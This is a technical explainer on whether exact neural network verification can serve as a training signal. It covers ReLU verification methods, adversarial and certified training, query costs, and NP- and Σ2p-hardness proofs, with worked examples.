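# Exact neural network verification as a training signal: is it feasible?

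## What an exact training signal is and what it may cost

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a neural network has a stated property on every input in a given set, or finding an input on which the property fails. Testing is weaker because it only checks the network's outputs on a finite sample. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that the input space is effectively infinite, so a network that does well on a large sample can still fail on other inputs. A verifier avoids this problem by reasoning about whole regions of inputs at once.

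Engineers usually run a verifier after training has finished. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples, measures its error with a number called the loss, computes the gradient (how the loss responds to a small change in each weight), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. If the verifier later finds a violation, the engineer has no obvious way to repair the network. *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) argues that even a fast verifier is of limited use on a network that violates the property, because its output does not show how to change the network.

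One remedy is to run the verifier during training and use its results to update the weights. Many researchers have done this with approximate verifiers. Doing it with an exact verifier is much harder, and whether it is feasible depends on how a result can be converted into a weight update, how many results training needs, and how much computation each one takes.

### Specifications, networks and verifiers

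A specification is a precise statement of a set of inputs and the property the network's outputs must have on all of them. Dvijotham and colleagues write it as the inequality c·φ(x) + d ≤ 0 for every x in the set S, where φ(x) is the network's list of outputs and the constants c and d define the property. For an image classifier, S might contain every image whose pixels each differ from a given photograph by at most some small amount ε, and the property is that no wrong label scores higher than the right one. For a controller, S might be a region of physical states, and the property that some energy-like quantity falls at each time step, which is the standard way to prove stability. A classifier needs a separate specification for each photograph, while the controller may need only one or a few in total, and this greatly affects how much computation verification takes.

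The networks in question are mostly ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to each resulting number, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If we fix which side of zero each ReLU's input falls on, the whole network becomes a single linear function, which is easy to maximise. The difficulty is that n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of sides.

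An exact verifier, also called a complete verifier, is a program that, given enough time, either proves the specification or returns a counterexample, which is an input that violates it. An incomplete verifier is faster, and its proofs are sound, but it may answer "unknown". Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, note that a time limit makes the distinction less clear, because an exact verifier that runs out of time also leaves the question open. However, a longer limit lets an exact verifier settle more questions, which is not an option for an incomplete verifier.

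Exact and incomplete verifiers can give very different results. On small digit classifiers, Tjeng and colleagues computed the smallest pixel change that makes the network choose a particular wrong label, and compared it with the lower bounds that incomplete verifiers could prove. The best bound was less than half the true value. At that ratio, a network that withstands changes of up to 0.1 would be certified only for changes below 0.05. The comparison did not include networks trained to suit the verifier, as in certified training.

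### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input, two ReLUs and one output:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

When x is positive, the first ReLU outputs x and the second outputs zero. When x is negative, the first outputs zero and the second outputs −x. So y is the absolute value of x, and its maximum is 1, at both ends of the range. Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. We can easily see that this is true, but a program has to prove it by arithmetic on the weights.

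The method that takes the least compute is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron through the network. The first ReLU receives x, which lies in [−1, 1], so its output lies in [0, 1]. The second receives −x, which also lies in [−1, 1], so its output lies in [0, 1] too. Adding the upper limits gives 2. This bound is certified, meaning the true maximum provably cannot exceed it, but 2 is more than 1.5, so the result is "unknown". The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two ReLUs as if they were independent, when an output of 2 would need x = 1 in one and x = −1 in the other.

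Both ReLUs here are unstable neurons, meaning that their inputs can be positive or negative over the input set. If the set were [0.2, 1], the first would always pass its input through, the second would always output zero, and the intervals would be exact. Only unstable neurons create hard cases in a ReLU network.

Branch and bound deals with them by splitting the problem into cases, bounding each case, and splitting again wherever the bound is still too loose. One split on the sign of x is enough here. For x in [0, 1], the second ReLU outputs zero and the first at most 1, so y is at most 1. For x in [−1, 0], the ReLUs swap roles and y is again at most 1. Both bounds equal the true maximum, and together they prove the specification.

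A better relaxation proves y ≤ 1 without splitting. A relaxation replaces the exact behaviour of a unit with a simpler, larger set so that bounds can be computed quickly; IBP is the crudest one. The triangle relaxation bounds each unstable ReLU from above with a sloping line. If the input v lies between l (negative) and u (positive), the ReLU's output is at most (v − l)·u/(u − l), the straight line through its values at the two ends. With l = −1 and u = 1, the line is (v + 1)/2, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ≤ 1. Unlike the intervals, the lines account for both ReLUs depending on the same x.

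We should not read too much into that success, because the common relaxations can be exact for only some functions. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) worked out which ones in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. Interval bounds are inexact on every ReLU network that computes the absolute value. For every convex piecewise-linear function of one input, there is some network on which the triangle relaxation is exact. With two inputs, however, they prove that no finite ReLU network makes it exact even for max(p, q), the larger of two numbers. For example, max(p, q) can be written as q + ReLU(p − q), with p and q between 0 and 1. The relaxation's upper bound on the ReLU then gives a bound of (p + q + 1)/2 on the output, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, although the true maximum is 1. Splitting on the sign of p − q removes this error, because the output is p in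 one case and q in the other, and neither exceeds 1.

Exact verifiers use relaxations for speed and splitting to reach a definite answer. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how one of the strongest current verifiers does this. The program first attacks the network, following gradients in search of a counterexample. If the attack fails, one pass of linear bounds may prove the specification. Branch and bound starts only if both steps fail. It processes tens of thousands of subproblems in parallel on a graphics processor and runs further attacks on them. If the time budget runs out before the verifier finds a proof or a counterexample, the result is "inconclusive".

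Exact verification can take very many splits in the worst case. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, describes a network that adds up one copy of the two-ReLU unit above for each edge of a graph, where each copy takes the difference between two inputs. The network's maximum equals the graph's maximum cut, which is NP-hard to compute.

### The worst case as a training loss

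Ordinary training minimises the average loss over sampled inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a different objective at the centre of the field:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a training input, y now for its correct label, S for the set of allowed changes to the input, and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss, the largest loss that any allowed change to x can cause. Training is the outer minimisation. An exact training signal is the exact value of the inner maximum, ideally along with an input that attains it.

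Computing it is as hard as exact verification, as De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, explains, so training methods substitute a number that errs on one side or the other:

loss at an attacked input ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from a certified bound

Adversarial training uses the lower bound on the worst-case loss, usually computed with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss and returns it to the allowed set whenever it leaves. It can stop at a local maximum when a higher one exists elsewhere, so the bound may be too low. Certified training uses the upper bound, which may be too high, either alone or mixed with the lower bound.

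The argument for an exact method is that attacks miss some violating inputs, and that surviving an attack does not prove that none exist. Tjeng and colleagues ran an exact verifier and found violating inputs that PGD had missed. Mądry and colleagues, however, had some evidence that the left-hand gap is too small to justify an exact method. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images from two standard datasets, and for each image the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. If those losses were close to the true maximum, an attack that needs little compute would find nearly the worst case nearly every time. But an attack's results do not show which inputs it missed, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated, much higher peaks in the loss might exist where gradient methods do not reach.

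### From an answer to a weight update

In this example, the small network has two adjustable weights, a and b, which both start at 1. Its output is a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x), which also serves as the loss. When both weights are positive, the worst case is the larger of the two. The specification requires that the output never exceed 0.9, so the starting network violates it. A verifier's result can be used to update the weights in four ways, which differ considerably in what they provide.

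The least informative answer a verifier can give is yes or no. If a is lowered from 1 to 0.999, the verdict is still "violated". The verdict changes only when the larger weight crosses 0.9, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives gradient descent no direction in which to move the weights. It can still serve as a stopping rule or help choose between finished networks.

An exact maximiser, meaning an input at which the loss is highest, is far more useful. By Danskin's theorem, if this worst input is unique, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient of the loss at that input, held fixed. Near the current weights, the two losses are equal to first order. Training therefore doesn't require differentiating through the solver, which can be a black box that runs for an hour on different hardware, as long as it returns the right x. If a were 1.1 and b were 1, the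 worst input would be x = 1, the gradient there would be 1 for a and 0 for b, and a step would lower a, as it should.

When several inputs tie for the worst-case loss, training on only one of them can fail to reduce that loss. With a = b = 1, the inputs x = 1 and x = −1 both give the worst-case loss. If the verifier returns x = 1, training lowers a but not b, so the worst-case loss stays at 1. The loss can even rise if the two weights share parameters. Suppose a = s + 2c and b = s − 2c, starting from s = 1 and c = 0. At x = 1 the gradient is 1 for s and 2 for c. A downhill step of size 0.01 gives s = 0.99 and c = −0.02, so a falls to 0.95 but b rises to 1.03, which raises the worst-case loss. A smaller step would also raise it, but by less. Lowering s while leaving c unchanged would reduce it.

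Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that the gradient at any single worst input gives a direction of descent. They showed that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and inferred that it must fall in the opposite direction. That inference holds for smooth functions, but when several inputs tie for worst, the worst-case loss has a kink and can rise in both directions. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) corrected the error and gave a counterexample in which the loss rises at any learning rate. Danskin's theorem itself is sound, and it implies that the slope of the worst-case loss in any direction is the largest of the slopes at the tied inputs, so a direction that is sure to reduce the loss has to take all of them into account.

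It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Minimising a maximum tends to create ties, because training pushes down the highest peak until it meets the next one. Latorre and colleagues built a method that combines several maximisers, and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, robustness rose faster early in training. But plain PGD training did better on ReLU networks with batch normalisation (a common rescaling step between layers), a result they say current theory cannot explain. Still, an exact verifier that returns one worst input per call does not supply everything a descent step needs. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that an approximate maximiser can give a misleading direction if it is badly suboptimal.

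Counterexample-guided training, or CEGIS, requires less of the verifier, which can return any input that violates the specification rather than the worst one. Such an input is often easier to find. The loop trains the network, searches for a violation, adds it to the training data, and trains again. On the example, the verifier might first return x = 1, and training lowers a to 0.9. The next call returns x = −1, and training lowers b. The third call returns a proof, and the loop stops. Old counterexamples stay in the data, which guards against the repair at x = −1 undoing the one at x = 1. In general, the loop is not guaranteed to finish, because a network with thousands of inputs may have endless new violations close to the old ones.

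The remaining option is to differentiate a certified bound directly. The bound is an explicit formula in the weights, so its gradient can be computed like any other. In the example, intervals give a bound of a + b, and following its gradient downhill lowers both weights at once and never gets stuck on a tie. Li and colleagues report that computing the linear bounds in alpha-beta-CROWN takes about as long as one ordinary gradient pass, and every step of the calculation is differentiable.

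The drawback is that training then optimises the bound, including its slack. To certify an output of at most 0.9 with intervals, training must reduce a + b to 0.9, say 0.45 each, and the resulting network never outputs more than half of what the specification allows. The triangle relaxation would certify the same limit with a and b at 0.9 each. Real networks show the same effect on a larger scale. Baader and colleagues describe IBP training as a strong constraint that severely reduces accuracy. Training with tighter relaxations has mostly produced worse networks, because the tighter bounds are harder to optimise. An exact signal would have no slack, but the experience with tighter relaxations is a reason for caution about how easy it would be to optimise.

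### The query budget

Suppose a training run makes 200 passes, or epochs, over 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. If it makes one exact query per image per epoch, it needs 10 million queries. The figures below are illustrative and assume one device that answers queries one at a time.

| Time per query | Time for 10 million queries |
|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 2.8 hours |
| 1 second | 116 days |
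| 1,000 seconds | 317 years |

A bound that takes about as much computation as a gradient pass belongs near the top of the table, at least for small networks. Exact verification has usually fallen in the lower half. Tjeng and colleagues reported mean times between 3.5 and 312 seconds per image on eight processor cores, depending on the network and how it was trained. For two of their networks, one exact pass over the test images took about ten hours, roughly as long as training the network. The illustrative run amounts to a thousand such passes, which would take more than a year. Hardware and algorithms have improved greatly since then, but researchers have used much of the gain for larger networks and harder specifications. In 2026, De Palma allowed up to 600 seconds per image for the check after training. If every query reached that limit, the illustrative run would last 190 years.

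An exact verifier's compute should be compared with that of the attack it would replace. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks, they used 7 steps per image on CIFAR-10 and 40 on handwritten digits, with each step taking about one gradient pass. An exact method has to justify the computation it needs beyond that.

Adding devices shortens the run only up to a point. Queries about different images are independent, so a thousand devices cut the wait from 116 days to 2.8 hours, though the computing bill stays the same. But training steps have to happen in order, because each one starts from the weights the last one produced. With 250 images per step, the run has 40,000 steps. If each step waits for its answers, the run takes at least 11 hours at one second per query, or 463 days at 1,000 seconds, however many devices are available. Each step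 also has to wait for its slowest query, which in branch and bound can take far longer than the typical one.

Four quantities determine how much computation is needed in every case: the time per query, the number of queries per training step, how often the check runs, and how much work carries over from one step to the next.

Most attention goes to the time per query, which depends on the network's weights as well as its size, since training can reduce the number of unstable neurons. The number of queries per step depends on the specification. For example, a ten-class image classifier may need nine per image, one for each wrong label. Nine exact answers still do not quite give the exact worst-case loss, because the highest score for each wrong label may occur at a different input. A standard loss that combines all nine of these scores can therefore be higher than the loss at any single input.

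A training loop does not have to run the exact verifier at every step. To save computation, it can train for an epoch without exact verification, then call the verifier once and feed any counterexamples back into training. The weights change between calls, so each result is exact only for the weights that were checked.

Carry-over is the least settled of the four. Weights change only slightly in one step, so counterexamples from the previous step are good candidates for the current one, and testing each takes one forward pass. Proofs are harder to reuse, because a proof about the old weights may not hold for the new ones and has to be rechecked. Dvijotham and colleagues found one way to share work with an incomplete method. Their bound depends on a set of auxiliary numbers, and any choice of those numbers gives a valid bound, so they trained a second network to guess good ones for each image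 instead of solving an optimisation problem every time. A poor guess loosens the bound but cannot make it false. Exhaustive search can't tolerate poor guesses in this way, because a proof that omits even one case is invalid.

Together, these quantities can change the answer completely. If a controller has a single specification that covers its whole region of states, the training loop can call the exact verifier just once per epoch. At 1,000 seconds a call, verification over 200 epochs takes 2.3 days, compared with 317 years for the image classifier at the same speed per query.

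## A logic formula turned into a network: the proof that exact verification is hard

Exact verification is very unlikely to have an algorithm that is fast on every network. Such an algorithm would also give a fast way to solve 3-SAT, a logic problem for which decades of work have produced no fast algorithm. "Fast" here means polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³, as opposed to exponential growth such as 2ⁿ.

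### Finding a violation and proving safety

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses over variables that can be true or false. Each clause joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. For example, (A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D) is a formula with two clauses. An assignment of true or false to each variable satisfies a formula if it makes at least one literal in every clause true. The problem is to decide whether such an assignment exists. Checking one assignment is quick, but n variables have 2ⁿ assignments.

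3-SAT belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. For 3-SAT, the certificate is a satisfying assignment. In the class coNP, every "no" has such a certificate. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. 3-SAT is NP-complete. The hardness results below assume that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm (P ≠ NP), which most computer scientists believe.

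For a neural network, "does some allowed input violate the specification?" is the NP question, because a counterexample proves a "yes". "Is the network safe on every allowed input?" is the coNP question, because a counterexample proves a "no", and no short certificate for a "yes" is known in general. An exact verifier answers both questions, since each answer is the opposite of the other. But a lucky guess can expose a violation in one forward pass, while a proof of safety may have to cover an enormous number of cases. This favours counterexample-guided training, which needs only violations until its last call to the verifier.

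### Four ReLUs per clause

To prove that verification is hard, researchers translate formulas into networks. Soltanalian gives a particularly clean translation, built to study whether random noise in the weights makes verification easier. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A literal's value is x if the variable appears plainly and 1 − x if it appears negated. Each clause gets four ReLUs:

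- three literal units, one per literal, each computing ReLU(value − 1/2), which the output layer multiplies by 2/3;
- one overflow unit, computing ReLU(average of the three values − 1/3), which the output layer subtracts.

A true literal has value 1, so its unit contributes 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, while a false literal contributes nothing. With two or three true literals the total would be too high, so the overflow unit removes the excess.

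| True literals in the clause | Literal units add | Overflow unit subtracts | Clause's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The network adds up the outputs of all clauses, so on true-or-false inputs it counts the satisfied clauses and divides by three.

But a verifier also has to cover fractional inputs. If each clause output the average of its literal values, capped at 1/3, then setting every input to 1/2 would give every clause the full 1/3, whether or not the formula is satisfiable. The literal units prevent this because they output 0 unless the literal's value exceeds 1/2.

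Fractional inputs never help, because rounding every input to 0 or 1, with 1/2 going up, never lowers a clause's output. If none of the clause's literals has a value above 1/2, all three literal units output zero and the overflow unit can only subtract, so the clause outputs at most 0 before rounding and at least 0 after. If k of the literals, at least one, have values above 1/2, and these values sum to s, the literal units add (2s − k)/3 and the overflow unit subtracts at least (s − 1)/3. The clause therefore outputs at most (s − k + 1)/3, which is at most 1/3 because s cannot exceed k. After rounding, those k literals are true and the clause outputs exactly 1/3. For example, literal values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0 give about 0.13, and rounding raises this to 0.33.

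Rounding therefore never lowers the output of any clause, so some true-or-false input attains the network's maximum. If the formula has m clauses and u is the fewest that any assignment leaves false, the maximum is exactly (m − u)/3.

Suppose a formula has eight clauses on three variables, one for each possible pattern of negations. Each assignment makes exactly one clause false, so m = 8, u = 1 and the maximum output is 7/3, about 2.33. If a second copy of another clause replaces the one that is false when all three variables are false, the all-false assignment satisfies the formula and the maximum rises to 8/3, about 2.67. Both networks have 32 ReLUs, but the specification "the output never exceeds 2.5" is true only of the first network.

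The same construction works for any formula if the threshold lies between (m − 1)/3 and m/3. A proof of the specification shows that the formula is unsatisfiable, and rounding a counterexample gives a satisfying assignment. Writing down the network takes time roughly proportional to the length of the formula, so a polynomial-time exact verifier would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

The network is ordinary, with one hidden layer, at most three inputs to each hidden unit, and all weights between −1 and 1. Soltanalian also checked the formula for the maximum on 18 random 3-SAT instances, whose networks had 72 to 188 ReLUs. A mixed-integer solver found the predicted maximum every time, up to rounding error.

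### From Reluplex to a single hidden layer

The original version of this argument is in an appendix to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced one of the first practical exact verifiers. Each clause becomes a unit that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − sum of the three literal values), which is 1 if any literal is true and 0 if none is. The network adds these outputs, and the verification question is whether the sum can equal the number of clauses.

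This works if the inputs are 0 or 1. To keep fractional inputs close to those values, Katz and colleagues gave each input x an extra output, ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), with ε very small, and required it to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, noticed that this requirement excludes no fractional inputs. At x = 1/2, for example, both ReLUs output zero, which is allowed. They replaced the extra output with ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues fixed the gap slightly differently in a later version of their paper.

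Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the other half of the proof, which must show that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues had used the violating input as the certificate, but real numbers can have infinitely many digits, and they had not shown that a violating input with a short representation always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list recording whether each ReLU is on or off. Fixing that list makes the network linear, so linear programming can find a violating input with that on-off pattern, or show that none exists, in polynomial time. Their expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also supplied the missing bound on the number of digits and extended membership in NP to every piecewise-linear activation function. Despite these gaps, nobody seems to have doubted the theorem.

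Later work showed that simpler networks are also hard to verify. The Reluplex construction needs more outputs than inputs because it checks every variable separately. According to *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024), Weng and colleagues showed in 2018 that one output is enough if the number of layers can grow. Sälzer and Lange then proved hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output, with inputs between 0 and 1. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard if every weight and bias is −1, 0 or 1, or if each ReLU has only one input.

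Froese and colleagues described the case of one hidden layer and one output as open, although Sälzer and Lange's construction had already covered it for the unit box. Their proof adds the important result that the hardness does not depend on the input set. They start from a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights and ask whether the nodes can be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. This problem is NP-complete. Their network, a weighted version of the maximum-cut network described earlier, adds up each edge's weight times |xᵢ − xⱼ|, where xᵢ is the input for node i. If the inputs are 0 for one group and 1 for the other, the output is the total weight of the edges between the groups.

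Allowing fractional inputs again doesn't change whether the output can be positive, because the output at any input is a weighted sum of the outputs at such splits. For example, with three nodes and inputs 0, 0.3 and 1, the output is 0.3 times the total for separating the first node from the other two, plus 0.7 times the total for separating the third node from the other two. If the output is positive, at least one of those splits has a positive total.

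This network has no bias terms, so halving all the inputs halves the output. If the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive at inputs as close to zero as we like. Froese and colleagues can therefore shift the network's origin to any point inside the input set, and the problem remains hard for every set that contains a small ball. For image classifiers, shrinking the allowed pixel change ε does not remove the worst-case hardness, because a network can have all its kinks inside the set, however small the set is. A smaller ε usually still makes verification easier in practice, because fewer neurons are unstable over a smaller set.

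### Approximate answers are hard too

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) state in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, a result they credit to the earlier paper on surjectivity. This matters for training because a training signal might not need the exact worst case. A number guaranteed to be within a factor of two of it would be quite useful, and one within a factor of ten might be too.

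The graph network outputs 0 when all its inputs are equal, so its maximum over a box is either 0 or positive, and telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. An estimate within a factor of 1,000 of the maximum would be 0 in the first case and positive in the second, so it would distinguish them. The same argument works for any fixed factor. So unless P = NP, no certified bound computable in polynomial time, including interval bound propagation and the linear bounds in alpha-beta-CROWN, can stay within a fixed factor of the true maximum on every network.

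That is less serious than it sounds, because the argument relies on maxima of zero, where a relative error means very little. If we add 100 to the network's output, the same absolute error becomes a small relative one. For the 3-SAT network, Soltanalian uses a theorem of Håstad, by which it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than nine-tenths of them. The network's maximum is m/3 for the first kind of formula and at most 3m/10 for the second. An estimate accurate to 5 per cent would separate them, so even that accuracy is NP-hard to achieve in the worst case. A rougher estimate is easy, however. If each clause involves three different variables, a random assignment satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average, so the guess m/3 is never more than about 14 per cent too high.

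### Choosing the weights adds another level

So far the weights have been fixed, but training has to find them. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) studied how much harder finding the weights makes the problem.

The image-classifier specification requires that no change of up to ε alter the label. They proved that finding an input that violates it is NP-complete, so proving robustness around even one input is coNP-complete. They then asked whether training could succeed at all, that is, whether any weights keep the label the same for all allowed inputs. They proved that this problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if a program could get the answer to any NP question in a single step.

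The extra level comes from putting "there exist weights" in front of "for all inputs". When the weights are fixed, a counterexample is a certificate that anyone can check with a forward pass. In the training problem, the natural certificate is a set of robust weights, and checking it requires exact verification.

Suppose a network has one adjustable weight w and one input y, both of which can be 0 or 1, and that it gives the wrong label exactly when w and y differ. Then w = 0 fails at y = 1, and w = 1 fails at y = 0. Neither weight is robust, but showing this takes two counterexamples because each rules out only one weight. With n such weights there are 2ⁿ settings, and a counterexample may rule out only a few, so counterexample-guided training may need a very large number of rounds in the worst case.

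Marro and Lombardi use the same idea to prove the general theorem, starting from a formula whose variables fall into two groups. The network's weights encode the first group and its inputs encode the second. Every coordinate of the given input is 1/2, and the attacker can change each one by up to 1/2, which is enough to reach every true-or-false assignment of the second group. The network always gives label 0 at the given input, and elsewhere it gives label 1 exactly when the formula is true. Robust weights therefore exist exactly when some choice for the first group makes the formula false for every choice of the second. Deciding whether such a choice exists was already known to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

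This bears directly on exact training signals. Even a black box that answered every verification query instantly would not make robust training easy in the worst case, assuming the standard conjecture that each level of this hierarchy is strictly harder than the one below. (A polynomial-time verification algorithm would be another matter. It would prove P = NP, the levels would collapse into one, and the training problem would become polynomial as well.)

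It is less clear how far this result applies to real training. Without some restriction on the weights, the problem would be trivial, since a network that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust. Marro and Lombardi therefore let the problem include a rule for which weights are valid, and the rule in their proof is that each adjustable weight must be 0 or 1. Real training instead has continuous weights and requires accuracy on data. Their printed definition states that validity "implies" robustness, which any invalid weights would satisfy automatically, but the proof requires both validity and robustness. The proof also assumes inputs of fixed precision, as in digital images, because it builds units that jump from 0 to 1 between neighbouring input values.

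Ordinary training is also hard in theory, yet engineers train networks every day. Froese and Hertrich proved in 2023 that training ReLU networks is NP-hard even with a fixed number of inputs and no robustness requirement. Marro and Lombardi argue that the extra level tends to matter in practice, because logic formulas with "there exists" followed by "for all" are much harder for current solvers than plain satisfiability problems. They conjecture that robust training behaves the same way. The analogy is suggestive but rather weak, because a logic solver has to answer the formula it receives, while an engineer needs only one network that works and can change the architecture if training fails.

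Marro and Lombardi suggest moving the exact check from training to deployment. Their method, Counter-Attack, runs an exact attack on each input and flags the input if the attack finds a different label within distance ε. If an attacker changes the label of a clean input x by moving it to x′ within that distance, then x is also within ε of x′, so the check on x′ finds a different label and flags x′. This avoids the search for robust weights but requires a hard query for every input in deployment, and if the network is rarely robust, the method will flag nearly every input.

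### What the theorems leave open

Each of these proofs builds a network to encode a difficult problem, and none of them implies that gradient descent produces such networks. Soltanalian says that his result does not rule out polynomial-time verification for networks with few inputs, few unstable neurons, or safety margins created by training. A training loop can influence the last two of these conditions.

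Sälzer and Lange's certificate records which ReLUs are on and which are off, and each on-off pattern can be checked with one linear program. If the verifier can establish that all but k of the ReLUs are stable, at most 2ᵏ patterns remain. Ten unstable neurons give only 1,024 linear programs, but thirty give about a billion. The verifier can sometimes solve far fewer than this. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, although 300 ReLUs have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible on-off patterns. The search succeeded because it could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs.

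NP-hardness also concerns how running time grows with the size of the problem, so it gives no minimum time for a network of a particular size. For example, an algorithm that takes 2 to the power n/100 steps is exponential and one that takes n¹⁰ steps is polynomial, but at n = 1,000 the exponential algorithm takes 1,024 steps and the polynomial one takes 10³⁰. The polynomial algorithm doesn't become faster until n is about 13,700. The only way to find out whether a drone controller with a few hundred neurons takes a second or a century to verify is therefore to run the verifier.

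Marro and Lombardi's experiments provide some evidence about trained networks. They trained small networks, with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, in several ways on two datasets, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. For about 2,250 test images from each dataset, they used an exact mixed-integer solver to compute the smallest change that alters the label, and compared it with the best result from a pool of seven quick attacks. The attacks' distances were on average 4 per cent too large on the digits and 2 per cent too large on CIFAR-10. So on these networks an approximate method came close to the exact answer, although no fast method can do so on every network. The whole study took about 45,000 processor-core hours on a cluster, while a faster version of the attacks, with nearly the same accuracy, ran in about 8 hours on one desktop machine.

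That is a fairly strong argument for using attacks rather than exact queries as an everyday training signal, at least on small networks. But the comparison leaves out the cases where the exact solver failed to prove it had found the smallest change, which averaged 12 per cent for the digits and 16 per cent for CIFAR-10. Those may well be the hardest cases, and the attacks could have done worse on them.

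## Whether few inputs, random noise or faster logic algorithms remove the hardness

The networks in these hardness proofs often have one input for every logical variable, their weights fit together exactly, and they are hard to verify only because problems such as 3-SAT are hard. A real network may have just a few inputs, and its weights come from a noisy training process. And in October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms for 3-SAT that are faster than a widely used hypothesis allowed. Few inputs, noisy weights and faster 3-SAT algorithms might each make exact verification easier, but none of them removes the hardness in general, and only having few inputs helps much in practice.

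### Counting linear pieces

A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ possible on-off patterns, but many may never occur. In the two-ReLU network that computes the absolute value of x, every nonzero x turns exactly one ReLU on, so only two of the four patterns matter.

With two inputs and one hidden layer, each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of inputs. The lines cut the plane into regions, and the network is linear on each region. A new line crosses each earlier line at most once, so the tenth line, for example, meets at most nine others. They divide it into at most ten segments, and each segment cuts one region in two. The tenth line therefore adds at most ten regions, the hundredth adds at most 100, and 100 lines make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + ... + 100) = 5,051 regions. For d inputs, the same reasoning gives a limit of

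C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + ... + C(n, d)

linear pieces, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n ReLUs.

An exact verifier can solve one linear program for each piece and take the largest result. The times below assume one millisecond per piece, for illustration.

| Inputs | Most pieces with 100 ReLUs | Time for all pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 | 5 seconds |
| 5 | 79 million | 22 hours |
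| 10 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 615 years |
| 20 | 7.1 × 10²⁰ | 22 billion years |

With two inputs, checking one specification after each of 200 training epochs would take about 17 minutes in total. With 20 inputs the method is infeasible, even though the number of pieces is still far below the roughly 10³⁰ on-off patterns. Faster linear programming would reduce the time per piece but not the number of pieces.

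Soltanalian used a variant of this method to find the exact maximum of networks with three inputs and 32 ReLUs. When the inputs are limited to a box, such a network reaches its maximum at some point where three planes meet. Each plane is either a face of the box or the boundary where a ReLU switches on or off. Six faces and 32 ReLUs give 8,436 triples of planes to check, compared with 4.3 billion on-off patterns.

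Each additional hidden layer multiplies the maximum number of pieces. Within one piece of the first layer, every ReLU in the second layer again receives a linear function of the inputs, so the second layer cuts that piece by the same rule. With two inputs and 100 ReLUs per layer, two hidden layers give at most 5,051² pieces, or about 26 million, and three give at most about 129 billion. The 2026 paper on parameterized hardness by Froese and colleagues describes an algorithm that lists the pieces layer by layer. For d inputs and h hidden layers of n ReLUs each, it takes about n^(hd) steps, times a polynomial in the length of the network's description.

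Depth can make even a one-input network complicated. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying it twice gives two peaks, and each further application doubles the number of peaks. Twenty applications use 40 ReLUs and produce 1,048,576 linear pieces. This network is easy to maximise, but Froese and colleagues prove that finding a violation is NP-hard for one-input networks in general if the number of layers can grow.

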